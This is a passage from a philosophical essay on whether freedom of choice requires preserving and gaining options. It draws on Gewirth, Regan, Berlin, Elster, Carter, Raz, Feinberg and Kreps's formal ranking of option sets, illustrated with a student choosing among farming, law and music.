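Martin Golding held that the statement "I must have freedom and well-being" has no normative force. Gewirth replied in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* that the "must" expresses a requirement the agent endorses, because it concerns the conditions of the agent's own action. He then argued that the agent must therefore claim rights to freedom and well-being and grant the same rights to all other agents.

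If the argument works, an agent largely loses the option, which Kant and Broome allow, of escaping the commitment by giving up the end. A climber who gives up climbing no longer needs ropes. But if she starts growing tomatoes instead, she still needs her health and her liberty, and she will need them for any later pursuit, so she could escape the commitment only by having no purposes at all.

Gewirth divides the goods that make up well-being into three kinds. *Basic goods* are the preconditions of acting at all. They include life, health, physical integrity and mental equilibrium, as well as the food, clothing and shelter that sustain them. *Nonsubtractive goods* are whatever an agent needs to keep its capacity for action undiminished, such as not being the victim of theft, slander or broken promises. *Additive goods* are whatever it needs to expand that capacity, such as self-esteem, education,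 income, wealth, and virtues like prudence and courage.

For the student, recovering from pneumonia would be a basic good. If a thief takes her cello, or her uncle breaks his promise of a place on the farm, she loses a nonsubtractive good. A law or veterinary degree would be an additive good. Nonsubtractive and additive goods correspond fairly closely to preserving and expanding options, though Gewirth has in mind an agent's general capacity to act rather than the number of things it can do. A cellist who practises for a year, for example, may expand her capacity without gaining a new career.

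Gewirth's argument supports the three kinds of goods unequally. A burglar cannot rob a house if he is dead or delirious, so basic goods are necessary to him in the strict sense that Kant's principle requires. Nonsubtractive goods are necessary only in part, since many victims of slander or cheating still achieve most of what they set out to do. Additive goods increase an agent's capacity to achieve its purposes, but an agent that can already achieve them does not need the increase. The burglar can succeed tonight without temperance or a higher income. Gewirth can reply that additive goods make success more likely over the whole range of purposes an agent may come to have. This may be true, but then the agent needs a reason to care about purposes it does not have.

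John Rawls avoided that difficulty in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by building the reason into his starting point. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. They can still agree that they want what he called primary goods, which a rational person is presumed to want whatever else she wants. His list includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls's people want more of these goods, not just enough, which is closer to step (7) than anything in Kant. He conceded that some of them may turn out not to want more, perhaps for religious reasons, but thought they would lose nothing by asking, because nobody has to take what she is offered. The student differs from them because she knows a good deal about what she wants and would have to spend a week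 on her application.

### The worshipper of Baal

Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, tests Gewirth's argument on an agent called Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal commanded. Zeke has reason to want the law to leave Baal's worshippers alone. Regan sees no reason why he must also want the freedom to worship Baal's rival Marduk, since he regards that worship as an abomination. The two freedoms are easy to separate, since many states have allowed one religion while banning another. Gewirth's defenders answer that freedom is a single general capacity, so Zeke values all of it when he values his own use of it. Regan finds this somewhat plausible for the inner power to choose, but not at all plausible for freedom from legal interference.

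Zeke may not even want the inner power. If Baal cares only that certain bodies make certain movements at certain times, Zeke could be content to have the priests move his limbs with electrodes in his brain. He might welcome an irresistible compulsion to worship Baal because it would keep him from changing his mind. He would then no longer be an agent, but being an agent now does not commit him to valuing his future agency.

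Regan thinks that Gewirth runs together two claims, which can be written like this:

- For every purpose *p*: if an agent has *p*, it values being free to pursue *p*.
- An agent values this: that for every purpose *p*, if it has *p*, it is free to pursue *p*.

The first claim is true of Zeke, who admits that if he worshipped Marduk, he would want the freedom to do so. But he does not now want this freedom for the Marduk-worshipper he might become, so the second claim is false of him. Gewirth needs the second claim to show that every agent values a freedom broad enough to cover purposes it does not have.

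To show that Zeke does not escape merely because he is a fanatic, Regan describes Zelda, who also worships Baal but thinks she may be mistaken. She wants to be free to follow Marduk or Ishtar if she comes to believe in them. But she considers the worship of Dagon so degraded that she could take it up only if she were brainwashed or lost her mind, and she has no wish to protect that option. Regan denies that she must protect it just because she admits she could be wrong. She may be wrong about Dagon now, but her later reasoning may also be wrong, and she can sensibly judge that a later conversion is more likely to be an error than a discovery. Many ordinary people would rule out some way of life on similar grounds.

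According to Regan, Gewirth can reach his conclusion only by assuming an agent that wants to be free to pursue its future projects, whatever they turn out to be. Regan dislikes this assumption and thinks it is false of most people. But step (1), in which the student says that she values her freedom of choice for its own sake, comes close to this assumption. Someone who means this cares about being able to set ends that she does not now have. So Regan's objection defeats the claim that *every* agent must value the means to whatever ends it may set, but it leaves open whether an agent that accepts (1) must value them.

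That depends on what the student's avowal covers. Regan thinks people are committed to more than the means to their own projects, because they have reasons for valuing those projects. A pianist who reflects on why her playing is worthwhile may find that the same reasons apply to the violin, poetry and perhaps botany, and she should then value the freedom to pursue those too. But she need not value the freedom to play video games if she thinks they are a stultifying waste of time. The student might value her freedom just as selectively. She would then have reason to protect the means to worthwhile lives, including some she doesn't want to lead, but could be as indifferent as Zelda to the means to other lives.

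### Necessary means and useful ones

Even if the student values her freedom without any such restriction, the means-end principle commits her only to what she cannot do without, and she can do without most options. Suppose each career she keeps up has a 60 per cent chance of still being open next year, independently of the others. With only one, she has a 60 per cent chance of having a career to go to. With two, the chance that both will have closed is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so her chance of having at least one rises to 84 per cent. A third raises it to about 94 per cent and a fourth to about 97 per cent.

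None of these careers is a necessary means to having a career next year, but each of them helps. For that to give the student a reason to apply to law school, she needs a different principle, perhaps that one should raise the chance of achieving one's ends when what one gives up is small enough. This seems sensible, but it requires her to weigh the added chance against what she gives up. If law is her third career, it adds about ten percentage points to her chance, and she may reasonably think that a week's practice is worth more. If it is her second, it adds 24 points, and the case for applying is much stronger.

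Some means serve every option at once, and these come closer to being necessary. If the student loses her sanity or her ability to read, all four careers become less likely, and having further careers in reserve won't help her much. This is why Kant turns to general powers and Gewirth to general goods. Cudd, in *Wanting Freedom*, extends the point to social conditions. She defines autonomy roughly as the ability to act on one's own desires and beliefs and to follow one's own plan of life. She argues that anyone who wants autonomy ought also to want the social conditions that support it, because people depend on others at the beginning of life and often at the end, and because their choices make sense only through a language and institutions that others have built. Without schools, for example, the student would have had far fewer options, even though a school is not itself one of her options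 in the way that farming is.

An agent may have to give up too much to protect even its general abilities. Gewirth mentions that an agent may want to smoke even though smoking undermines its well-being. Regan agrees that a dancer should quit smoking if it spoils her dancing. But if she had to quit because smoking interferes with abilities for purposes she has never considered, she would have to quit dancing too, since training as a dancer prevents her from developing many other abilities.

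A person may also lack reason to preserve a condition that her ends require. Regan borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A mathematician may want to stay alive in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A gourmet may hope to eat at every three-star restaurant in France for as long as he lives, yet have no wish to prolong his life in order to do it. He must be alive to dine, but his plan gives him no reason to stay alive. The student may value her freedom in the gourmet's way, wanting to choose her own ends for as long as she lives. In that case, (1) would not commit her to preserving even her life, the first item on Gewirth's list.

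### Making goals attainable by wanting less

Step (2) has its own weakness, because a person can make all her goals attainable without preserving any means. She can bring more goals within reach, which takes money, training and luck, or she can give up the ones she can't attain.

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, born a slave in the first century, recommended shrinking G. In the *Discourses*, recorded by his pupil Arrian, he describes a free man as one who lives as he wishes, and says that people become free by removing their desires rather than satisfying them. He holds that property, reputation, public office and even the body depend on other people or on fortune, while judgments and desires depend on oneself, so a person who cares only about his judgments and desires can never fail to get what he wants. A tyrant can chain his leg but cannot constrain his will. If the law school, the orchestra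 and the uncle all turned the student away, Epictetus could make her goals attainable again by teaching her to stop wanting what they offered. She would then have very little to preserve under step (4) apart from a sound mind.

In his 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin called this strategy the retreat to the inner citadel, a fortress that neither tyrants nor accidents can reach. He thought it might bring serenity but could not be what people mean by political liberty. If it were, a tyrant who trained his subjects to want only what he allowed would have set them free.

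Berlin later saw that his own essay was open to the same objection, because it had described liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. In his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he corrected this by counting obstacles to possible choices as well as actual ones, which is also how defenders of negative liberty reply to the case of the contented slave. He now wrote that a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to her, how wide they are open and how much they matter, whether or not she wants to go through them.

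Berlin's correction suggests a better version of step (2), which should concern goals that an agent *might* set as well as those it already has. A sensible version can require only a range of such goals, because nobody would be free if freedom required being able to attain every goal one might set, such as living for a thousand years or being in two places at once. This revision would not move Epictetus, who never claimed that his teaching opened doors. He wanted a freedom that no one could take away from him, even with every door closed. Someone who accepts (1) in his sense has no use for (2). De Beauvoir's reply to the man at the closed door, that a power without any project is an abstraction, would probably not have troubled Epictetus.

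### Sour grapes

Epictetus had to work at wanting less, but most people who lower their desires do so without noticing. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fox as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983) and called its change of mind adaptive preference formation. He distinguished this from the deliberate character planning that the Stoics practised. The fox's desire changes because frustration is unpleasant, without the fox choosing to change it.

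Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose the law school rejects the student on Monday and by Wednesday she finds law dull. If a late offer would revive her interest, her distaste was probably sour grapes. But if she had already spent a month in a solicitor's office and been bored there, she has learned something about law, and a late offer would make no difference.

Elster did not want to leave wants out of freedom altogether, as Berlin's correction does. He proposed that a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that she is free to do and *autonomously* wants to do. On this measure, contentment does not make a slave free, because wants that have adapted to slavery are not autonomous. But the measure also implies that veterinary medicine adds nothing to the student's freedom if her lack of interest in it is autonomous. It therefore conflicts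 with step (5), which counts every added option.

Elster also noticed that a person who can do otherwise has some assurance about her own wants. If farming is the only career left to the student and she loves it, she may wonder whether she loves it because she has nothing else. She can rule that out if law and music are still open to her. So even a student who is certain about farming has a reason to keep one alternative open. This reason is modest and does not require her to collect more alternatives, since one good one may be enough.

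Adaptation can also weaken how much the student values freedom itself. Cudd argues that people who lack freedom desire it less, and that having some makes them want more. If this is right, a person who loses enough of her options may stop valuing her freedom as an end. On the wide reading of the means-end principle, she is then coherent, because she has given up the end. The principle treats her the same as someone who thought carefully and decided that other things mattered more. Elster's distinction separates the two cases, but it concerns how people acquire their values, and a person can be consistent in values that she acquired in a bad way.

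Step (2) therefore holds in a revised form: freedom of choice requires a range of goals that the agent could attain if it set them, whether or not it wants them now. Neither Epictetus's student nor the fox could meet this requirement by wanting less. The requirement applies only to an agent that values being able to choose and pursue ends. Someone who values only the capacity to set ends needs only to believe that she might succeed, as the tunnelling prisoner does. Together with step (3), the revised version commits the student to preserving whatever she would need to have any such range, including a sound mind and freedom from other people's control. It also commits her to preserving a particular career if losing it would leave her with too few. How many are too few depends on whether a third or fourth career adds anything to her freedom, and neither Kant nor Gewirth explains how to tell.

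## Whether options have value apart from what is chosen

The student needs a range of careers that she could really enter, and how wide it must be depends on what each career adds. Step (5) counts every added option as more freedom, including options she will never take. Suppose she will farm whatever happens. Philosophers disagree about whether having law and music as options is still worth anything to her, and whether she would gain anything from also being able to become a vet.

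### The costs of choosing

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin uses examples to show that an option can harm even a person who never takes it. He was attacking the assumption, which people often make, that extra choice can't hurt because nobody has to use it. On that assumption, the student is better off having the option of vet school if she wants to be a vet, and can ignore it if she doesn't. Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension*, sorts Dworkin's examples into seven kinds of harm.

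Choosing takes time and effort, so the student would lose a week's practice to her application even if she then went to the farm. Choice also brings responsibility. Parents once had no control over whether they had a child with Down's syndrome. Now that doctors can detect the condition before birth, parents in countries that permit abortion can decide, and other people may hold them to account for their decision. Relatives may also pressure a person who has a choice. The student's parents might not have minded her becoming a farmer if she had failed her exams, but they may mind if she turns down law to do it.

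Dworkin also answered Rawls's point that nobody has to use extra liberty. He replied, as Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice*, that everyone else gets the liberty too. A woman who would never pollute a river may still object to a law that lets her neighbours do it.

David Velleman pointed out in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that an offer can take something away. If I invite you to dinner, you can come or decline, but you can no longer simply be absent. Before her uncle made his offer, the student could stay off the farm without deciding anything. Now she can stay off it only by turning him down. So an agent that gains an option may lose the possibility of going without it by default.

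How often extra options do harm is partly an empirical question. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 studies of whether people do worse with more options and found an average effect of almost zero, with some studies showing harm and others a benefit. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) proposed that harm depends on factors such as time pressure, how complicated the options are and whether people already know what they want. The student has a deadline on Friday and doesn't know what she wants, so she may well suffer this week. But most of the studies concerned shopping, and the benefits of a slightly better career over forty years could outweigh a bad week.

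None of this refutes (5). Parents who would rather not have had to decide are still freer than parents who couldn't decide, though Dworkin argues that they may be worse off. His cases bear on (7), because they show that any commitment to gaining options must compete with other things a person cares about. On his view, the student should apply to law school if the option is worth the week and the worry, but she has no standing duty to look for a fourth career. Stanners argues that whether a new option harms someone also depends on features of the person and her situation, such as a weak will or too little confidence in her own judgement.

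### Freedom for the sake of projects

Dworkin accepted that choice has value and asked only whether more of it is always better. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), denied that people value freedom of choice for its own sake. He thought that our projects matter most to us, and that we should be free to revise them because they are so important and we may be wrong about them. He argued that if freedom were valuable in itself, a person would live better the more she exercised it, and would do well to decide afresh each morning what sort of person to be. Kymlicka found this perverse, because a good life is full of commitments that people do not keep reconsidering.

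This is a good argument against valuing the *exercise* of choice without limit, but a person can value having options without wanting to reconsider them every day. Someone may be glad that her front door isn't locked from the outside and still spend the evening at home. Kymlicka's own reason for valuing freedom suggests that the student should keep enough options open that she could leave music if she came to think it a waste of her life. One decent alternative might be enough, and she would need a fourth career only if she had doubts about the first three.

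One could go further and hold that we value freedom only for letting us get what we most want, because we most want it. If the student most wants to farm and always will, the options of law and music are then worth nothing to her. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall challenges this view by describing a person who gets whatever she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it, but has no control over it herself. The student would be in this position if her uncle knew her so well that he enrolled her each year in whatever she would have picked. Her life would conform to her values, but she wouldn't be shaping it. A defender could answer that if she wants a say, she is not getting everything she wants. Wall replies that a person who values having a say already agrees that it adds something to a life. The defender can still insist that it adds nothing for someone who doesn't care about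 it, and neither side seems to have a further argument to settle the point.

In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor argued against measuring freedom by counting options. He compared Britain with Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had fewer traffic lights per head in Tirana than there were in London. Few Londoners worshipped in public, but nearly all of them had to stop at lights several times a day. Someone who only counted restricted acts could therefore conclude that Albania was the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, and concluded that people's freedom depends on how much the things they cannot do matter to them.

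This comparison of the two countries is unfair, because Albania also stopped its people from emigrating and from criticising the government, and a full count of restrictions might well have found more in Albania. But if we compare only the two restrictions, Taylor's point still holds, since a ban on worship takes away more freedom than red lights do, however often one has to stop. If he is right, the student would lose a good deal of freedom if she could no longer become a musician, and less if she could no longer become a lawyer. Being able to become a vet would add almost nothing to her freedom.

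### Carter's non-specific value

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter defended the counting of options. Arguments like Taylor's overlook what he called non-specific value. By his definition, quoted in Schmidt's *Freedom and Its Distribution* (2013), a thing has non-specific value if its value cannot be described wholly in terms of the good that particular instances of it bring about. Money is his example. People want money to buy a bar of chocolate or a Mozart recording, but they also want it for whatever they will turn out to desire, so the things they now plan to buy do not account for all of its value to them.

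Any non-specific value that freedom has could be intrinsic, if being free is good in itself; constitutive, if freedom is part of something larger that is good in itself, such as an autonomous life; or instrumental, if having options tends to lead to other goods, whichever options they are. The instrumental kind is easy to miss because philosophers often assume that valuing options as means requires valuing each one for its particular results.

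Carter's argument for instrumental non-specific value, like the parents' reasoning in Kant's example, starts from ignorance of future ends. The student doesn't know which options will be useful to her at forty, so she has reason to want options in general. The psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that people typically underestimate how much they will change, which suggests that she has more reason to want many options than she thinks. A similar argument applies to whole societies, which learn from free people's experiments in living.

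This is probably the most persuasive case for wanting options one has no plans to use, but it does not support step (1). It rests on a preference for flexibility, which would disappear if the student became certain about farming. To show that she should keep up law even then, Carter must appeal to intrinsic or constitutive value.

Ignorance is also rarely complete. Schmidt imagines a benevolent dictator who must give people options without knowing their individual tastes. The dictator knows that most people prefer juice to muddy water, so he will offer juice. The student can't predict her values at forty, but she can tell she is more likely to want music than a career in an industry she has always despised. So, on this argument, she has more reason to protect some options than others.

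Carter measures freedom by the extent of physical action open to a person, in space and time. He does not want to weight options by their worth, because he thinks this would confuse how much freedom a person has with how much good it does her. Schmidt points out that this measure has some odd results. Freedom of speech, in itself, amounts to the freedom to make small movements of the larynx, and Carter concedes that it adds little except through the other freedoms it helps people gain or protect. An astronaut who can fly almost anywhere between the earth and the moon, but can never land or contact anyone, would be far freer than anybody on earth. Schmidt also imagines a Devil who has read Carter's book and wants to give people as much freedom in hell as they would have in heaven, which he does by offering them thousands of terrible options.

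Schmidt prefers a hybrid measure, on which every added option makes a person freer, but more valuable options add more freedom. Carter objects that there can be no principled rate for weighing number against value, and so no reason for value to count for 40 per cent rather than 10. Schmidt answers that Carter chose his own measure, physical extent, by the same method of testing a theory against our judgements about cases, so it is no better justified. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the two measures are equally justified, and does not supply a principled rate.

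On either measure, the student loses some freedom if law school becomes impossible and gains some if she qualifies as a vet. Someone who values freedom as such therefore has a reason to keep all three careers open and to seek a fourth. Neither measure determines whether that reason is strong enough to justify giving up a week of practice. On Carter's measure, learning to drive might even add more to her freedom than qualifying as a vet would.

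### Rose and Vasilij

If options are valuable in themselves, two people who do exactly the same thing could still differ in how well their lives go. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, gives an example. Vasilij lives in Moscow in the 1970s, agrees completely with the Party, feels no coercion and is perfectly happy. Rose lives in New York, belongs to the Communist Party, spends all her free time on propaganda and is perfectly happy too. Pellegrino models Rose as having ten options and Vasilij as having one, and stipulates that being a Communist is the only option of any value. Many people still think that Rose has the better life. If they are right, her life must be better because of the nine options she doesn't take.

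*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) describes a pair of cases from Sen. Two people starve, one because he has no food and the other because his religion tells him to abstain. One could object that they do different things, since only the second is fasting. But as Gustafsson observes, the second man's starving counts as fasting because he could have eaten, so the explanation still depends on an option he did not take. Gustafsson himself concludes, from formal conditions on option sets, that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value.

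The lives of Rose and Vasilij differ in more than their options. Vasilij would have to deal with the police if he changed his mind, so a reader may be objecting to the power that other people have over him. He may also agree with the Party only because he has never had the chance to disagree, as with Elster's fox and the grapes. A fairer test would leave out both factors. Suppose two women farm neighbouring valleys and love the work, but a landslide has cut one of them off from every other occupation. She came to love farming before the landslide and doesn't know it has happened. Here it is much less obvious that her neighbour's life is going better than hers.

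Pellegrino uses three other lives to raise a different objection. Ludwig has played the piano since he was five, never chose to, and has had a rewarding life. Franz, the son of poor peasants, discovered the violin late and chose it. Wolfgang has moved freely from one failed enterprise to the next and achieved nothing. If only freedom counted, Wolfgang would rank equal to Franz and above Ludwig. Pellegrino thinks, plausibly, that Franz has the best life and Wolfgang the worst. But Carter never claimed that only freedom has value. Someone who values both freedom and achievement can rank the three lives as Pellegrino does.

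Even so, adding the two values together may give implausible results. Suppose a worthwhile option is worth 10 and each option after the first adds 0.1 for the freedom it brings. A person whose only option is worthwhile scores 10, while a person with 102 worthless options scores 10.1. Pellegrino uses the name "liberal repugnant conclusion" for the claim that, for any set containing something worth doing, a larger set of worthless options ranks above it. A defender of freedom's independent value can avoid this conclusion by supposing that each further option adds less than the last. If the second option adds 0.1, the third 0.05 and so on by halves, the total added never reaches 0.2, so no number of worthless options can outweigh the worthwhile one. Every option still adds something, as (5) requires, but after the first handful, each new option adds very little to the student's freedom.

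Pellegrino holds that freedom has no value of its own but enables other things to have value, or to have more of it. He compares it to pleasure, which usually makes things better but makes a wrong worse when someone enjoys committing it, so what a thing contributes can depend on what it accompanies. On this view, Rose's activism is worth more than Vasilij's because she is free to do otherwise, and the other nine options are worth nothing in themselves. The student would then have reason to keep some alternatives to farming, so that farming is worth more when she chooses it. Because Pellegrino adds that greater freedom gives greater value to the rest of a life, she would also have some reason to seek a fourth career. But if she kept adding career options and pursued none, her freedom would have nothing to make more valuable.

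### What a person turns down

Thomas Hurka's *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) explains how an option can matter even when the agent doesn't take it. An agent with only one option brings about one thing. An agent who takes one option out of ten does that thing and also brings it about that she does none of the other nine. Hurka thinks it is good for people to have effects on the world that they intend, and choosing from ten options gives a person more of these. For example, Rose, who has other options, makes herself a Communist and also makes herself *not* a banker or a Republican, while Vasilij, who has no other option, can take credit only for making himself a Communist.

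Hurka's argument requires that the student be able to enter law school at the moment she decides against it. Wall considers someone who deliberates between several options, picks the only one that was available, and, on learning this, judges that his choice lacked something. Similarly, if the law school had already filled its last place, the student hasn't turned law down, even if she thinks she has. And if she lets Friday pass because she forgot the date, she has lost the option of law without rejecting it.

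So Hurka gives her a reason to keep all three careers open until she chooses, and then to close two of them by choosing, because the effects that make options valuable come only from giving some up. A fourth career would give her another option to reject, provided she seriously considered it. The same is true of dentistry and plumbing, so if every rejection counted equally, she should spend her youth qualifying for careers in order to reject them. Hurka therefore needs a way to count important rejections for more than trivial ones.

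In *Consequentialist Options*, Suikkanen finds a different value in choosing from several options. He defends act-consequentialism, the theory that an action is right only if no alternative would have better consequences. Critics object that the theory leaves people hardly any moral freedom. Suikkanen answers that an outcome can be better because the agent was permitted to choose something else. For example, she can learn whether she is brave only by choosing freely in a risky situation. A poem is worth more if a poet chose its words to express her thoughts than if a computer generated the same words at random. And when others let a person make her own decisions, they recognise her ability to make them. He also mentions the idea that such choices are good for their own sake, but he finds it hard to assess and does not rely on it.

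Suikkanen illustrates this with invented numbers for a woman called Jill. If morality required her to do charity work, the result would be worth 200 units. A trip to Paris would be worth 150 if it were required, but 210 if she chose it when charity work was also permissible. Since 210 is more than 200, it is better that she be permitted to go, and so she is. Staying in bed rises from 20 to 240 when she can choose it from a still larger set. Ignoring a friend's call, chosen from a larger set again, rises only from –30 to 100, which is less than 240, so it stays forbidden. The bonus for free choice is 60 units for Paris, 220 for staying in bed and 130 for ignoring the call. So even in Suikkanen's own example, a larger set can bring a smaller bonus.

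Suikkanen counts as options the things a person is morally permitted to do, and the student is already permitted to become a vet, though she lacks the training. If the law school rejects her because of her grades, nobody has judged her incapable of running her life, as her parents would if they ordered her to study law. But the rejection does limit what her choice can express. Choosing the cello over a legal career shows people how much she cares about music, which her choice would barely show if she had no alternative. Also turning down veterinary medicine, which never interested her, would show almost nothing more. So Suikkanen's account gives her a reason to keep at least one serious alternative to the career she prefers, but hardly any reason to look for a fourth career.

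### An adequate range

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described two people who have choices all day but are not autonomous. A man has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food but can barely move, so he has only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, and almost every choice she makes could kill her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she never has a chance to think of anything else.

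The man in the pit is a problem for anyone who counts all rejections equally, since he can refuse to scratch either ear as often as he likes. Raz concluded that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, including both large and small decisions, and that variety matters more than number. A choice among a hundred identical houses offers less than a choice between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. According to Gustafsson, Raz also thinks that choice matters when the options involve different kinds of value, so that a reasonable person could prefer either, as with law and music but not with two farms that grow the same crops.

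Raz offered a rough test for whether someone has an adequate range of options. People have innate drives to move about, use their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. Someone's range is adequate if it lets her exercise all these capacities throughout her life, and also lets her decline to develop any of them. Once she has such a range, Raz's ideal does not require more. This resembles the supposition that careers beyond the second add no freedom, except that Raz's threshold depends on what the options are like. The student would pass his test without law, and very likely with the farm alone if she could still play the cello in the evenings.

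Wall finds the test too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish give their members plenty of opportunity to move about, love and think, but he doubts that they offer enough options for an autonomous life. He also notes that the test applies to human beings in general, though people differ in their existing commitments. He describes a man who has built his life around a family farm when competition drives such farms out of business. The man may have many occupations left and still be unable to live the life he chose. Wall calls options like the farm vital. If the student has organised her life around the cello since childhood, music may be vital to her in a way that law is not. She could then have too few options without music, even if she gained two other careers.

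Wall also denies that an adequate range of options is the best range to have. Even if Henry has enough options, concern for his autonomy is a reason to give him another that would engage his interest. But Wall doesn't think more options are always better, because people need to be able to make binding commitments, which close options later, and because some options tempt people away from their own plans. He would tell the student to protect music first. On his view, she would also have a reason to pursue a fourth career if it seemed likely to engage her, which veterinary medicine so far does not.

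### Options that lead to others

All these comparisons treat a career as a single option, but some careers lead to many further options. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), compared a life to a journey through a maze of railway tracks. A person has an open option wherever she can pull a switch either way. Feinberg called an option more fecund if it leads to a line with many more switches ahead, rather than to a line with none.

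Suppose that a lawyer could later go into politics, business or teaching, and that a farmer could only go on farming. Law and farming are one option each if we count the careers open to the student today, but law gives her four options and farming one if we count the occupations they lead to. On the second count, she should give up the farm if she had to give up one of them, and her week on the application looks better spent. A veterinary degree would be worth seeking if it led to work that none of her other careers could lead to. The general powers that Kant and Gewirth wanted people to protect score highest on this count.

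Taking an option can also leave a person with fewer options later. A shop that sells cigarettes gives its customers another option today. But tobacco kills up to half of those who use it and takes ten to fifteen years off a smoker's life, so a customer who becomes addicted can expect far fewer options over her lifetime. If she never starts smoking, being able to smoke doesn't reduce her later options. If (5) is about the options she has today, the cigarettes make her freer. If it is about the options she can expect over her whole life, they may make her less free, depending on how likely she is to start smoking.

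Feinberg came closest to (7) when writing about children. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he argued that children should reach adulthood with as many opportunities open as possible, so that they have the best chance of fulfilling themselves. The duty to keep those opportunities open falls on parents and the state, who hold the child's options in trust until she can choose among them. The student is now old enough to choose, so she does not wrong herself by deciding to play the cello, although her parents would have wronged her by keeping her out of school.

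## How rankings of option sets answer the question

Law is one option if we count the student's careers and four if we count the occupations they lead to, so whether (5) holds can depend on the method of counting. Economists have studied such methods formally since the late 1970s. They state conditions that a ranking of option sets ought to meet and prove which rankings meet them. Anyone who dislikes the resulting ranking must reject at least one condition, which makes it easier to see where people disagree.

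*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) starts with the smallest case, which has two options. Suppose the student prefers law to music. She may rank {law, music} and {law} equally, because she would choose law from either. She may rank the pair above {law}, because she cares about having a choice or thinks she may change her mind. If she compares the sets only by how much freedom of choice they offer, she may rank {law} and {music} equally and the pair above both. All these rankings are coherent, but (5) is true only if the pair offers more freedom than {law} alone.

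### Only the best option

The indirect utility rule gives a set the value of its best member. If the student values farming at 9, law at 7 and music at 6, her set of three careers has a value of 9. That value stays the same if the law school rejects her, or if she qualifies as a vet and values that career at 5. Only a new career she values above 9 would raise it. If we measured freedom by this rule, (5) would be false.

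*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) proves that a ranking follows this rule, for some ordering of the options, exactly when it meets one condition: if set A is at least as good as set B, then adding all of B to A makes no difference. This condition is sensible if only what the student ends up doing matters. {Farming} is at least as good as {law, music}, so adding law and music makes no difference to a student who is going to farm. But a student who accepts (1) will reject the condition, because she cares about being able to choose law or music even though she prefers farming.

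The rule also assumes that she knows which career she will want and that it will still be open when she chooses. If her uncle sells the farm, the value of her set drops from 9 to 7 with law still in it, or to 6 with only music left. So a second-best career is worth something whenever the best one may disappear. Her tastes may also change, and Kreps's main theorem deals with that possibility.

### Not knowing what one will want

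Kreps considered a person who chooses a set now and one member of it later. He assumed that she can rank all the sets consistently and that her ranking meets two conditions. First, adding options never makes a set worse. Second, if adding certain options to a set doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger set that contains it doesn't improve that one either. For instance, if farming adds nothing to {law, music}, it adds nothing to {law, music, veterinary medicine}. Unlike the indirect utility rule, these conditions allow the union of two sets to be better than either set alone.

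Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking meets the conditions ranks sets *as if* she were uncertain about her future tastes. We can write the value of a set A as

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where s runs over the tastes she may come to have, p(s) is the probability of each, and max u(x, s) is the utility of the best option x in A for someone with those tastes. She works out how good her best option would be under each possible taste and averages the results, giving more weight to the likelier tastes.

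Suppose there is a probability of 0.6 that the student will value law at 10 and music at 2, and a probability of 0.4 that she will value law at 3 and music at 8. Then:

- {law} is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2
- {music} is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4
- {law, music} is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2

With both careers open, she can become a lawyer if she turns out to prefer law and a musician if she doesn't. Having both open is worth 2.0 more to her than having only the better one, so she should keep music open as well as law if what she gives up to do so is worth less than that to her.

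This value is purely instrumental, because it comes from her ignorance of which career she will prefer. If a month in a solicitor's office raised the probability that she would prefer law to 0.9, {law} would be worth 9.3 and the pair 9.8, so music would add only 0.5. If the probability rose to 1, music would add nothing, and Kreps's rule would give the same ranking as the indirect utility rule.

Some options add nothing even for an uncertain student. Suppose she would value farming at 5 whatever her tastes turn out to be. Adding farming to {law} raises the set's value from 7.2 to 8.0, because she could farm if law disappointed her. Adding it to {law, music} changes nothing, because she would always prefer either law or music to farming. Likewise, veterinary medicine adds nothing unless she might come to like it more than all her other options.

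Applying to law school doesn't guarantee the student a place. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring 1999) extends the approach to choices whose resulting option set depends on uncertain events. If she is sure of music and has an even chance of a place at law school, she will end up with either both options, worth 9.2, or music alone, worth 4.4, for an average of 6.8. A guaranteed place at law school without music would be worth 7.2, so she would do better with that than with music and an even chance of law school.

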